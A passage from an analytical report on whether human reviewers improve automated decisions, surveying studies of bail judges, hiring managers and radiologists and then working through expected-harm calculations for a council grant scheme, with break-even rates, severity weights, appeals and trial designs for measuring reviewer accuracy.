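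Even if feedback works, many reviewers don't receive it. Lenders rarely find out which refused applicants would have repaid, so a loan officer may get better at avoiding bad loans but never learn that she turns away good customers.

All 370 results came from laboratory or online settings, and only 38 came from studies with more than one session. They therefore provide little evidence about a caseworker who has used the same tool for three years. Only two results involved a system that acted unless the person vetoed it, so the experiments barely tested the arrangement in which a person supervises automatic decisions by watching for problems, a role that Baum and Laux call a switch.

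### Judges who override a risk score

In US bail hearings, judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home, largely by predicting what each defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions.

The comparison is difficult because the data show what happened only to defendants whom judges released. Suppose an algorithm rates 100 defendants as dangerous, and a judge jails 60 of them and releases 40. If 10 of the 40 commit a crime, the algorithm looks wrong about the other 30. But the judge may have released those 40 because they had supportive families or steady jobs, so we can't infer much from them about the 60 in jail. Researchers can partly solve this problem where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, because a lenient judge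 then releases some defendants like those a strict judge jails.

The algorithm substantially outperformed judges working alone. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions. The results suggested that a key problem was judges responding to "noise", which is information that seems relevant to a case but doesn't help to predict the outcome. A loan officer would make the same mistake if she trusted applicants who sounded confident on the telephone when confident people were no more likely to repay.

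That study left open whether a judge who sees an algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it does better than the algorithm alone. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examined this using decisions from one US city. When judges overrode the recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

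If an office of 50 caseworkers had the same pattern, 45 would make better decisions by following the system's recommendation, but five would be catching real mistakes when they overrode it. The average would hide those five, so the office would have to compare overrides caseworker by caseworker. It might then send the five the difficult cases. However, a caseworker who overrides the system only four times a year could look excellent by luck.

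The result covers one city and a decision with a narrow purpose. The judges could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so the researchers could score them on that alone. A housing officer also weighs need, health and the effect on children, so scoring her only on whether tenants paid their rent would make some of her good decisions look like errors.

Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges use algorithms better. A follow-up study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and there was little change in how many defendants committed misconduct.

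The wording on the screen can change decisions even when the prediction stays the same. In Albright's research, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient bail decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%, although the risk predictions had not changed, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*. Testing how an organisation's staff respond to a score of 62 therefore does not show how they will respond when the screen also displays "refuse".

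### Managers who hire against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry and call-centre work. According to Carrier Management (2015), the test covered technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and fit for the job, and an algorithm turned the answers into a colour, with green for the strongest candidates. Managers saw the colour but could choose an applicant with a lower rating. The data included more than 300,000 hires.

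The main measure was how long employees stayed in the job. An early draft by Hoffman and colleagues estimated that introducing the test made employees stay about 15% longer. Managers who appeared to overrule the test more often than others with similar pools of applicants made worse hires on average. The early draft attributed this to bias. The 2015 version concludes more cautiously that managers often overrule a test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they have information the test doesn't capture.

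The study is good evidence that relying on managers' instincts cost these employers money. It is weaker evidence about harm to applicants, because it has no data on how well the rejected candidates would have done. It also measures success by length of service, which is the employer's standard. Someone who left after four months for a better job counted as a bad hire, though the job may have suited her well.

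### Radiologists and the same evidence counted twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which professional radiologists worked with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions did not.

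The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own judgement. The same shadow in an image may influence both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judgements.

A loan officer could make the second mistake when she sees both an applicant's missed payments and a score that is poor only because of them. Suppose 10% of borrowers with the applicant's income fail to repay, which is odds of 1 to 9, and missed payments double the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. If the officer treats the score as fresh evidence and doubles the odds again, they become 4 to 9, or 31%, and she may refuse someone whose real risk was acceptable.

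Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is best to send most cases either to a person alone or to the AI alone, and few to a person assisted by AI. This resembles having people review only the uncertain cases, except that the officer would usually decide without seeing the score.

Hospitals can often find out later whether a patient had the disease, but there may be no agreed right answer to whether someone deserved a discretionary grant. The finding about contextual information probably carries over more easily, because a caseworker who can see a letter from the claimant's landlord also has information the model lacks.

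### How far this applies to current language models

The experiments that Vaccaro and Berger analysed ended in June 2023, so they cannot include today's language models, which can read a whole application and write a reasoned recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that results differed with the type of AI and the year of publication, which is another reason not to assume the average holds for newer systems.

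Newer models could make human review more or less useful. In experiments, adding a person lowered accuracy when the AI was better at the task than the person, and more organisations will be in that situation if newer models outperform staff on more tasks. The models' fluent reasons may also recreate the condition that produced the clearest loss, in which people were given explanations but no feedback. But a model that quotes the payslip it relied on gives the reviewer something to check, which many older systems did not.

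To find out whether people, AI or the two together decide most accurately, a study has to include a condition in which the AI decides alone. Vaccaro and colleagues complained that early work on generative AI often left this condition out. If a supplier reports that caseworkers using its model were 20% more accurate than caseworkers without it, the model alone could still be more accurate than either group. The Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruiters and bankers, described earlier, examined discrimination and did not test which of the three was most accurate.

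### Why incident counts cannot rank the options

Since experiments say little about rare disasters, it is tempting to look at what has gone wrong in practice. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and used language models to label them. One label records who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed:

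- nobody could review or stop the act
- a person monitored the system and could step in
- a person approved or carried out each case
- a person acted, using the system as a tool

The study's results show whether companies had warned investors about such harms. They don't show how automated and reviewed decisions compare, although these levels seem suited to that comparison. Of the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could match to company filings, half involved a type of risk the company had never disclosed.

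Counting the incidents at each level of automation would not show which is safer, because nobody knows how many decisions organisations made at each level. Suppose the databases held 90 incidents from 9 million automatic decisions and 10 from 100,000 reviewed ones. The rates would be 10 and 100 per million, so the reviewed decisions would have gone wrong ten times as often. The adoption surveys quoted in the first section don't give these totals, because they count businesses, not decisions.

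The study counts a continuous episode as one incident, so all of Robodebt would count the same as a chatbot's threatening message to one student. It also puts an unreviewed chatbot message in the category in which nobody could intervene, although the message isn't a decision about anyone's benefits or job. An incident would probably count as reviewed even if a person just glanced at each case before approving it, because the label depends only on whether someone approved each case.

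Many harmful decisions are never recorded in a database. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Journalists are more likely to find a faulty program that refused 1,000 people for the same reason than 1,000 separate misjudgements by caseworkers. Automated decisions could have a higher count partly because their errors are easier to discover.

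Databases also differ in what they count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares definitions of an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while another repository includes events that could cause harm. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires an outcome such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. A wrongly refused loan might therefore appear in one source but not another.

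*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, shows how raw figures can mislead. In its main set of records, the failure had real consequences in 32 of 59 cases involving fully autonomous agents (54%), but in only 2 of 25 cases where a person had to approve the agent's actions (8%). The two groups of records came from different sources, however. Researchers' demonstrations and reports of weaknesses, which rarely involve actual harm, made up 23 of the 25 cases with approval but only 26 of the 59 with autonomous agents. When the registry's researchers adjusted a wider set of records for these differences, the shares were 45% for autonomous agents and 41% for those needing approval. They warn that there are too few records to make the adjustment reliable, so the registry doesn't establish whether approval makes a difference.

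### What average accuracy leaves out

Most of the experiments scored participants on the share of answers they got right, but two processes with the same score can treat people very differently.

Suppose two lenders each decide 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them from members of an ethnic minority, and each gets 500 wrong. At the first lender, 50 of the errors affect minority applicants, so the error rate is 5% for them and for everyone else. At the second, 200 of the errors affect minority applicants, so the error rate is 20% for them and 3.3% for everyone else. Human review can produce such a gap, as Albright's research on bail showed. The best judges in Angelova's study improved on both accuracy and fairness, so an organisation need not assume it must trade one for the other.

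Accuracy measures also give a late payment and an eviction the same weight. For example, a system might make 400 mistakes in 10,000 benefit decisions, including 40 that leave a family without money for food. Reviewers might raise the total to 450 but reduce the severe mistakes to 10. The system would be more accurate alone, but most people would prefer to keep the reviewers if the other mistakes were small and easy to correct. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that in radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth involving people who prevent rare but very serious errors, even if AI is more accurate on average. They propose measures that include the expected cost of each type of error.

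An experiment usually ends when the participant gives an answer, but a refused applicant may be able to challenge the decision. Suppose an automatic process wrongly refuses 500 people, and 150 of them ask for a review after reading a clear notice. If staff correct 120 of those decisions, 380 people are still wrongly refused. A process with human reviewers wrongly refuses only 420 people, but its letters don't mention how to object, and 10 people get their decisions changed. That leaves 410 people wrongly refused, 30 more than with the automatic process.

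But if only 7% of the 500 challenged their refusals, as with the fraud findings in Michigan, 465 would still be wrongly refused even if every challenge succeeded. The automatic process would then be the worse of the two.

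## Calculating the expected harm of each option

Averages from published experiments can't tell an organisation what its own reviewers would catch or spoil. For a yes-or-no decision, it can estimate this from three rates:

- the error rate (e), which is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong
- the catch rate (c), which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects
- the wrongful override rate (s), which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to a wrong decision

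An organisation has to measure these rates on real cases, which the next section covers. The numbers here are invented and describe a council's hardship grant scheme. The scheme receives 10,000 applications a year, and each results in a fixed grant or a refusal. The council could let its software decide every case (automation), or have a caseworker check every output before the decision goes out (full review).

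### The error rate with a reviewer

Under automation, the share of wrong decisions is simply e. Under full review, wrong decisions come from two places. The caseworker misses some of the system's errors, which gives e(1 − c), and she spoils some of its correct outputs, which gives (1 − e)s. Adding them gives:

Error rate with review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

This is lower than e only if the errors she catches outnumber those she introduces:

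e × c > (1 − e) × s

The formula works only if there are two possible outcomes, so that changing a wrong "refuse" always produces a correct "award". If the scheme paid varying amounts, a caseworker could replace one wrong amount with another, and the council would also need to know how often that happens.

Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, caseworkers catch 30% of its errors, and they wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs. The 30% is similar to the rate in a study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), where doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

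| | Output was wrong (500) | Output was right (9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker changes it | 150 errors caught | 190 errors introduced |
| Caseworker leaves it | 350 errors missed | 9,310 correct decisions |

Automation makes 500 errors and full review makes 540. Reviewers correct 30% of the wrong decisions but also reverse 2% of the correct ones, and there are 19 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones.

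A manager could easily miss this, because the 150 catches are memorable and nobody complains about a correct output that a caseworker unknowingly made wrong. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends recording four outcomes of review: an error corrected, an error accepted, a correct output needlessly changed, and an unclear case passed to someone else. The formula covers the first three, and the council can include the fourth by counting the decision the case finally receives.

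Leaving out s changes the question. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates staff checking claims for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, before the state pays them. In the simulation, a check either corrects an error or leaves it unchanged, and staff dismiss any false alarm. With no wrongful overrides, review can never make a decision worse, and the remaining question is how much staff time it takes. That assumption may be reasonable for experienced staff comparing a payslip with a typed figure, but it is optimistic for someone judging whether hardship is real.

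### Break-even values

The council can rearrange the condition to find how good its caseworkers need to be:

c > (1 − e) × s ÷ e

In the grant scheme this is 0.95 × 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.38, so full review reduces errors only if caseworkers catch more than 38% of them. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, calls this kind of threshold a switching value. Its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) defines it as the value a key variable would need to reach for an option to stop being good value for money. The council can calculate one for each rate. With the other two rates held fixed, review breaks even if s falls to about 1.6% or if e rises to 6.25%.

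If the software were wrong in 10% of cases, caseworkers would catch 300 of its 1,000 errors and introduce 180 new ones. There would then be 880 errors with full review, compared with 1,000 with automation alone.

The table shows the break-even catch rate for other combinations.

| System's error rate | s = 1% | s = 2% | s = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2% | 49% | 98% | Impossible |
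| 5% | 19% | 38% | 76% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% | 36% |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 16% |

"Impossible" means that even a caseworker who caught every error would introduce more than she removed. For example, if the software gets 1% of 10,000 decisions wrong and she wrongly changes 2% of the correct ones (s = 2%), she would remove at most 100 errors and introduce 198. Improving the software may therefore make a useful review harmful, even if the reviewers don't change.

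Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove an equivalent condition in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*: review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on the cases under review. They tested it on software that predicts whether a river is too warm for salmon. The formula gave a break-even reviewer accuracy of 93.05%, and the measured break-even accuracy was between 90% and 95%. In the grant scheme, caseworkers with the system's advice are right in 94.6% of all cases, and the system alone is right in 95%. But the condition applies only to the cases a person reviews, so the council could still improve accuracy by choosing well which cases to review.

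### Why sceptical reviewers can make things worse

A council with too low a catch rate might tell its caseworkers to trust the software less. They would probably catch more errors, but they would also overturn more correct outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the reviewer's job as signal detection, which means telling real signals from noise. Here c is the hit rate and s is the false alarm rate, and a reviewer who lowers their threshold for raising an alarm increases both.

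If the instruction raises the catch rate from 30% to 50% but doubles wrongful overrides from 2% to 4%, caseworkers miss 250 errors and introduce 380. The total rises from 540 to 630, although they catch 100 more errors. If the council instead gave them better evidence, so that the catch rate rose to 50% and wrongful overrides stayed at 2%, the total would fall to 440.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists things that stop people noticing warning signs, including badly designed screens, too little time and lack of training. Fixing these problems helps reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones, whereas telling them to be suspicious only changes how readily they object.

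Reviewers who see only a claimant's documents can't find errors that leave no trace in them, such as income from a job the claimant never mentioned, however carefully they read. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the documents and staff correct 80% of the flagged errors they check, so together they correct 64% of visible errors. If a fifth of all errors left no trace, they would correct about 51% of all errors (0.8 × 0.64).

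### Weighting refusals and awards

Some errors do more harm than others, so the council needs to count wrongful refusals and wrongful awards separately. Suppose the software refuses 4,000 applications, 300 of them wrongly, and awards 6,000, 200 of them wrongly. The council gives each wrongful refusal a weight of 5 and each wrongful award a weight of 1. Only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking of the options.

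Automation scores 300 × 5 + 200 = 1,700. Full review leaves 210 of the 300 wrongful refusals and adds 116 new ones, because caseworkers wrongly change 2% of the 5,800 correct awards. It also leaves 140 of the 200 wrongful awards and adds 74 by overturning correct refusals. Its score is 326 × 5 + 214 = 1,844.

Full review is worse on both counts, so no choice of weights could make it better than automation. The council could instead send only the refusals to a caseworker and pay the awards automatically.

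| Option | Cases reviewed | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful awards | Total errors | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 1,700 |
| Full review | 10,000 | 326 | 214 | 540 | 1,844 |
| Review of refusals only | 4,000 | 210 | 274 | 484 | 1,324 |

Reviewing only refusals cuts the expected harm score by 22% and takes two-fifths of the work of full review. The score falls partly because caseworkers don't see the awards, so they can't wrongly overturn them. This option also produces 74 more wrongful awards than automation, which the council has to be willing to pay for.

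Yu and colleagues show that how sure a system must be before it acts alone should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. In their example, missing a day that is too warm for salmon is 100 times as bad as having a person review the prediction, and a false alarm is three times as bad as a review. If the reviewer is always right, a person should check a "safe" prediction when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "too warm" prediction only when the chance is above 33%.

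The grant scheme's caseworkers make mistakes, so the thresholds for review have to account for them. Let p be the chance that the software's output is wrong in a particular case, c the chance that a caseworker corrects a wrong output, and s the chance that a caseworker overrides a correct one. A wrongful refusal counts as five times as harmful as a wrongful award, so reviewing a refusal is worthwhile if 5 × p × c is greater than (1 − p) × s, which means p is above about 1.3%. For an award, the factor of 5 moves to the other side, because a mistaken override creates a wrongful refusal, and the threshold is 25%. An average refusal has a 7.5% chance of being wrong (300 of 4,000) and an average award 3.3%, so the council should review refusals but not awards.

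### Reviewing a group the system judges badly

Suppose that 1,000 of the applicants have irregular earnings, which were rare in the software's training data, and that they account for 200 of the 500 errors. The software is wrong in 20% of their cases and 3.3% of everyone else's. If caseworkers review only these 1,000 people, they catch 60 errors and introduce 16. That leaves 156 errors in the group and 300 elsewhere, for a total of 456, the lowest of any option so far. Reviewing this group reduces the total if caseworkers catch more than 8% of its errors, whereas reviewing everyone else would require them to catch more than 58%.

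The option with the fewest errors may not have the lowest severity score. If the software refuses 400 of the group, 120 of them wrongly, and wrongly awards grants to 80 of the other 600, reviewing the whole group gives a score of about 1,554. Reviewing all refusals results in 28 more errors but a lower score of 1,324.

If the council has staff for only 1,000 reviews, it can do better by combining the two ideas. It would first review the group's 400 refusals, each of which has a 30% chance of being wrong, and then 600 refusals of other applicants. The score would be about 1,492. Reviewing one of the group's refusals prevents about eight times as much expected harm as reviewing anyone else's. Yu and colleagues prove that when the number of reviews is limited, it is best to start with the cases where review is expected to prevent the most harm, and that each extra review then prevents no more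 expected harm than the one before.

Targeted review still leaves the group with an error rate of 15.6%, nearly five times everyone else's. Its members also face all the extra waiting and scrutiny. If the group were an ethnic minority, the council would need to consider whether treating its members differently was itself discriminatory.

### Adding appeals

Suppose that, under every option, 20% of the people wrongly refused appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed. Appeals would then correct 16% of wrongful refusals. Under automation, that is 48 of the 300, leaving 252. Full review would leave 274, and review of refusals only would leave 176. The scores fall to 1,460, 1,583 and 1,156, and the options stay in the same order. Appeals at these rates have the same effect on the scores as lowering the weight of a wrongful refusal from 5 to 4.2.

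Appeal rates may be lower in practice. In 2024, patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public health insurance scheme for older people, appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. At those rates, appeals would correct about 28 of the council's 300 wrongful refusals. However, the 11.5% covers all refusals, and people with a good case may be more likely to appeal.

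As in Michigan, the number of successful appeals would be a poor estimate of e. Tribunals overturned 3% of first decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a UK disability benefit, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026*. But claimants have to ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal, and only 34% of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal. In 2019/20, the department or a tribunal changed about 19% of 780,000 decisions, based on figures in *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right* (2024).

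The ranking of the options can change if they offer different appeals. UK law guarantees human intervention on request only for solely automated decisions, so the council might offer an easy review after an automatic refusal and no review after a caseworker's refusal. If the easy review corrected slightly more than a quarter of automation's wrongful refusals, automation would cause less expected harm than having caseworkers review only the refusals.

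A successful appeal also comes late. The median time to complete a Personal Independence Payment reconsideration was 79 days in January 2026, down from 87 in October 2025, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*. Someone who needed £300 for food will already have suffered by then. If the council gave each of the 48 successful appellants a weight of 2 for the delay, automation's score would rise from 1,460 to 1,556.

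### How the ranking changes with each input

HM Treasury's worked example of sensitivity analysis recalculates a project's value with one cost 20% higher and then 40% higher. Applying the same method to the grant scheme gives the following severity scores, before appeals. Each row changes one thing from the original figures.

| What changes | Automation | Full review | Refusals only | Lowest score |
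|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,700 | 1,844 | 1,324 | Refusals only |
| Catch rate falls to 10% | 1,700 | 2,184 | 1,624 | Refusals only |
| Catch rate rises to 50% | 1,700 | 1,504 | 1,024 | Refusals only |
| Wrongful overrides fall to 0.1% | 1,700 | 1,223 | 1,254 | Full review |
| Wrongful overrides rise to 13% | 1,700 | 5,441 | 1,731 | Automation |
| The system makes twice as many errors of each kind | 3,400 | 3,008 | 2,568 | Refusals only |
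| Both kinds of error have a weight of 1 | 500 | 540 | 484 | Refusals only |
| Wrongful award weighs 5, wrongful refusal 1 | 1,300 | 1,396 | 1,580 | Automation |

Reviewing only refusals has a lower expected harm than automation as long as caseworkers catch at least 5% of wrongful refusals, so the council doesn't need a precise estimate of the catch rate, c, to choose between them. Full review has the lowest expected harm only if s, the rate at which caseworkers wrongly change correct outputs, is below about one in 500. Its ranking therefore depends on s, which organisations are less likely to have recorded than the other rates.

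The last row would fit a decision such as a firearms licence, where a wrongful approval is the worse mistake. Automation has the lowest score of the three options in that row, but reviewing only the approvals would score even lower, at 1,116.

Changing one input at a time doesn't account for how the inputs affect each other. As described earlier, reviewers may become less alert when a system makes fewer errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), participants' miss rate fell and their false alarm rate rose as the target became more common. If the council's supplier cut the software's errors from 10% to 5% and the catch rate stayed at 30%, errors under full review would fall from 880 to 540. If the catch rate also fell to 20% because errors had become rarer, the total would fall only to 590.

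### One fault that affects everyone at once

The formula gives an average, and two systems with the same average can be dangerous in different ways. Suppose the council's software normally makes 400 errors a year, but each year there is a one-in-20 chance that an update introduces a fault that wrongly refuses another 2,000 people. The expected number of errors is still 500 (400 + 0.05 × 2,000), but the actual number in any year is either 400 or 2,400. A council that tested the software in an ordinary year would record an error rate of 4% and not know about the risk of a fault.

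Review may prevent more harm from a fault like this than the formula suggests, because in the formula each error caught corrects only one case. A caseworker who notices that the software keeps refusing people with part-time jobs can tell her manager, who can stop it for everyone. If that happened after a month, the fault would cause about 167 wrongful refusals instead of 2,000. Full review would then result in 478 errors in an average year, compared with 500 under automation.

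That result depends on caseworkers recognising the pattern and on the council acting on their report. In Michigan, staff worked on many of the cases involving averaged wages, but the faulty method stayed in use. A regular check on a sample of automatic decisions might also find the fault, with far fewer reviews.

### Averages that hide differences between reviewers and groups

The rates c and s are averages across caseworkers, who may differ a great deal, as the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did. Suppose half the council's caseworkers catch 50% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct outputs, while the other half catch 10% and wrongly change 3%. The averages are still 30% and 2%, and the total is still 540 errors. But an applicant has a 3.5% chance of a wrong decision with a caseworker from the better half and a 7.4% chance with one from the other half. If the better half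 reviewed every case, the total would fall to 345, although each of those caseworkers would have twice as many files to read.

Overrides can also affect some groups of applicants more than others. Full review wrongly takes a grant away from 116 of the 5,800 people whom the software had correctly approved. If 1,000 of the 5,800 belonged to a minority and caseworkers reversed 6% of their awards, 60 of the 116 would come from that minority and the other 56 would come from the remaining 4,800 people. The overall rate would still be 2% and the score would still be 1,844.

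Differences in how reviewers treat groups can reduce unfairness as well as increase it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research finding that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation to 9%, from 20% under the algorithm alone. The council therefore needs separate values of e, c and s for each group it is concerned about.

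### Delay and privacy

Under full review, everyone waits for a caseworker, including the 5,800 people whom the software would have paid correctly straight away. If the council adds 0.1 to an option's score for each entitled person who waits, the score for full review rises by 610, for 6,100 people, to 2,454. The score for reviewing only refusals rises by 30, to 1,354, because only 300 of the people who wait are entitled to a grant.

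The weight of 0.1 is a guess, but researchers have asked people how they would trade speed against accuracy. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) described AI programs that decided welfare claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more people. On average, US participants accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and UK participants accepted 5 points more.

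Reviewing the refusals spares 90 people, or 0.9% of applicants, a wrongful refusal. Applied literally, the survey's rates would make this worth delaying everyone's decision by less than three days using the US figure, or little more than one day using the UK figure. This favours keeping reviews short or limiting them to people who would otherwise be refused. The conversion is rough because participants were judging imaginary systems with much larger losses of accuracy.

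Privacy is even harder to include in the score. Caseworkers open 10,000 files if they review every decision, 4,000 if they review only refusals, and none if decisions are fully automated. The council could give every opened file the same weight, but a file that mentions domestic abuse should count for more than one that contains only a payslip. It may be more honest to report the number of files beside the score. HM Treasury similarly tells officials to consider effects they cannot value alongside their summary figures.

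### Who sets the weights

The council counted a wrongful refusal as five times as harmful as a wrongful award, but other ratios would also be reasonable. An official responsible for the budget might choose a lower one, since each wrongful award uses money that another family could have had. A claimants' group might say that going hungry is 50 times worse than a council overpaying by £300.

In this example they don't have to agree on the ratio. Reviewing only refusals scores lower than automation whenever a wrongful refusal weighs more than about 0.82 times as much as a wrongful award, so an official who thinks the two errors equally bad and a campaigner who thinks a wrongful refusal 50 times as bad would both choose it. The exact ratio matters when options are closer, so the council can avoid some argument by calculating the ratio at which its choice would change.

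Official measures also weight errors, often implicitly. The US government judges states on their SNAP payment error rate, the total overpaid and underpaid as a percentage of the benefits issued. From October 2027, according to Chohlas-Wood, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The rate counts a dollar underpaid to a poor family the same as a dollar overpaid. The sample includes only households that receive benefits, so it leaves out families the state wrongly refused altogether. A state could therefore lower its measured rate by refusing more doubtful claims, including some from people who are entitled to benefits.

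HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK's general guidance on assessing public spending, defines social value as covering the wellbeing of the whole population, including how benefits and costs are distributed, and not just the interests of government or taxpayers. That gives the council a reason to count harm to applicants, but the guidance doesn't provide the ratio.

Asking the public won't necessarily settle how to weigh accuracy against speed either. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports that claimants were less willing than other people to accept AI in welfare decisions. People who did not claim benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to trade accuracy for speed, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants made up only about a fifth of the representative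 US sample in the earlier 2024 version of the study, so an average across the public would mostly reflect the views of people the decisions don't affect.

Priorities also vary with the decision. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the US about imaginary systems for *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. For hiring, 76% put equal treatment ahead of preventing staff from finding out whose sensitive data had trained the system, but for mortgages 60% put that privacy ahead of equal treatment. A council that borrowed its weights from another service could easily adopt priorities that its own applicants don't share.

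Some councils may decide that a harm is too serious to trade against anything else. Lonkar proposes limits for critical errors that a good overall score cannot offset. For example, the council could reject any option that wrongly refuses more than 10% of entitled applicants in any group, whatever its severity score. Lonkar also says organisations should fix weights and limits before they see test results, because a manager who already prefers one option can usually find a ratio that favours it.

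Elected politicians may make the final judgement. Amsterdam consulted residents while it developed Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications. According to openresearch.amsterdam, councillors then held a technical session on how it worked, how it was evaluated and the problem of measuring bias, and agreed in April to end the project.

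## Testing the options on real cases

The council has so far only assumed its three rates. It can measure the software's error rate before launch without affecting any applicant. To measure the catch rate and the wrongful override rate, it has to observe caseworkers using the software's output.

### Running the software silently

In a silent run, the software processes each real application and stores its answer, while caseworkers decide as before without seeing it. The run still uses applicants' personal data, so the council should complete its DPIA first. Suppose the scheme receives 2,500 applications over three months, and the software and the caseworkers disagree on 300. Each application has only two possible outcomes, so one side must be wrong in each disagreement, but the council doesn't yet know which.

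It therefore asks experienced staff who had no part in the original decisions to work out the right answers. These experts need more evidence than the caseworkers had, so they might ring the applicant or ask an employer for a missing payslip. They shouldn't know what the software or the caseworker decided, because either decision could influence theirs. Ideally, two experts judge each case separately. If they disagree on 8% of cases, a measured error rate of 5% depends partly on whose answers are treated as correct.

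The experts also have to check some cases where the software and the caseworker agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Here they check one in ten.

| | Cases | Checked by experts | Software wrong | Caseworker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and caseworker disagreed | 300 | 300 | 85 | 215 |
| Software and caseworker agreed | 2,200 | 220 | 4 | 4 |
| Estimated total | 2,500 | | 125 (5.0%) | 255 (10.2%) |

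The four shared mistakes scale up to about 40 among all 2,200 agreements. This is the weakest part of the estimate because it rests on only four cases, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to about 100. The software's error rate could therefore be between about 4% and 7%. Full review reduces errors only when the software is wrong in more than 6.25% of cases, so the council should check more of the agreements before relying on the 5% estimate.

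The last column gives the council its baseline, the error rate of staff working without AI.

### Planting errors among reviewers' cases

To measure the other two rates, the council needs cases in which caseworkers see the software's output and the experts already know the right answer. A caseworker who decides 400 applications will see only about 20 natural errors by the software, and experts would have to recheck all 400 to find them. It's quicker to take cases that the experts have already settled and attach a wrong recommendation to some of them.

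The usual 95% margin of error for a catch rate c measured on n planted errors is 1.96 × √(c(1 − c) ÷ n). With 200 planted errors and a catch rate of 30%, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way. Halving it would take 800 planted errors.

Planted errors should be about as common in the test as real errors are in ordinary work. If the council mixed 200 planted errors with 200 correct cases, half the recommendations would be wrong, and caseworkers would probably be more alert than usual. Keeping the share of errors at 5% requires 3,800 correct cases. The council needs these anyway to measure how often caseworkers wrongly override a correct recommendation. If that rate is 2%, the council could estimate it to within about half a percentage point.

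Even a trial of 4,000 cases would not settle whether full review makes more errors than automation. On these rates, full review makes 40 more errors in every 10,000 decisions, but the margin of error on that difference is about 53, so it might make slightly fewer. The trial is more useful for assessing review of refusals only, the option with the lowest severity score. That option causes less expected harm than automation if caseworkers catch at least 5% of wrongful refusals, and a measured rate of 30% is well above that.

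The planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones. A caseworker will notice a rent of £60,000 a month more easily than a plausible figure from last year's tenancy agreement. The council can base the planted errors on the 89 genuine errors that the silent run found. It should also use closed applications, so that no planted error reaches a real applicant.

### Results by group and by reviewer

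If ten caseworkers share the 4,000 cases, each sees about 20 planted errors. A caseworker who catches six has a measured catch rate of 30%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. The trial can therefore give a reliable average catch rate for the office, but it cannot rank the staff. To compare individuals, the council would have to keep planting errors for much longer.

The same difficulty arises with groups of applicants. If one applicant in ten has irregular earnings, planting errors at random puts only about 20 in that group. The council can plant extra errors there and give them less weight when it calculates the overall rate. It should also report wrongful refusals and wrongful awards separately, because the severity score weights them differently and caseworkers may be better at spotting one than the other.

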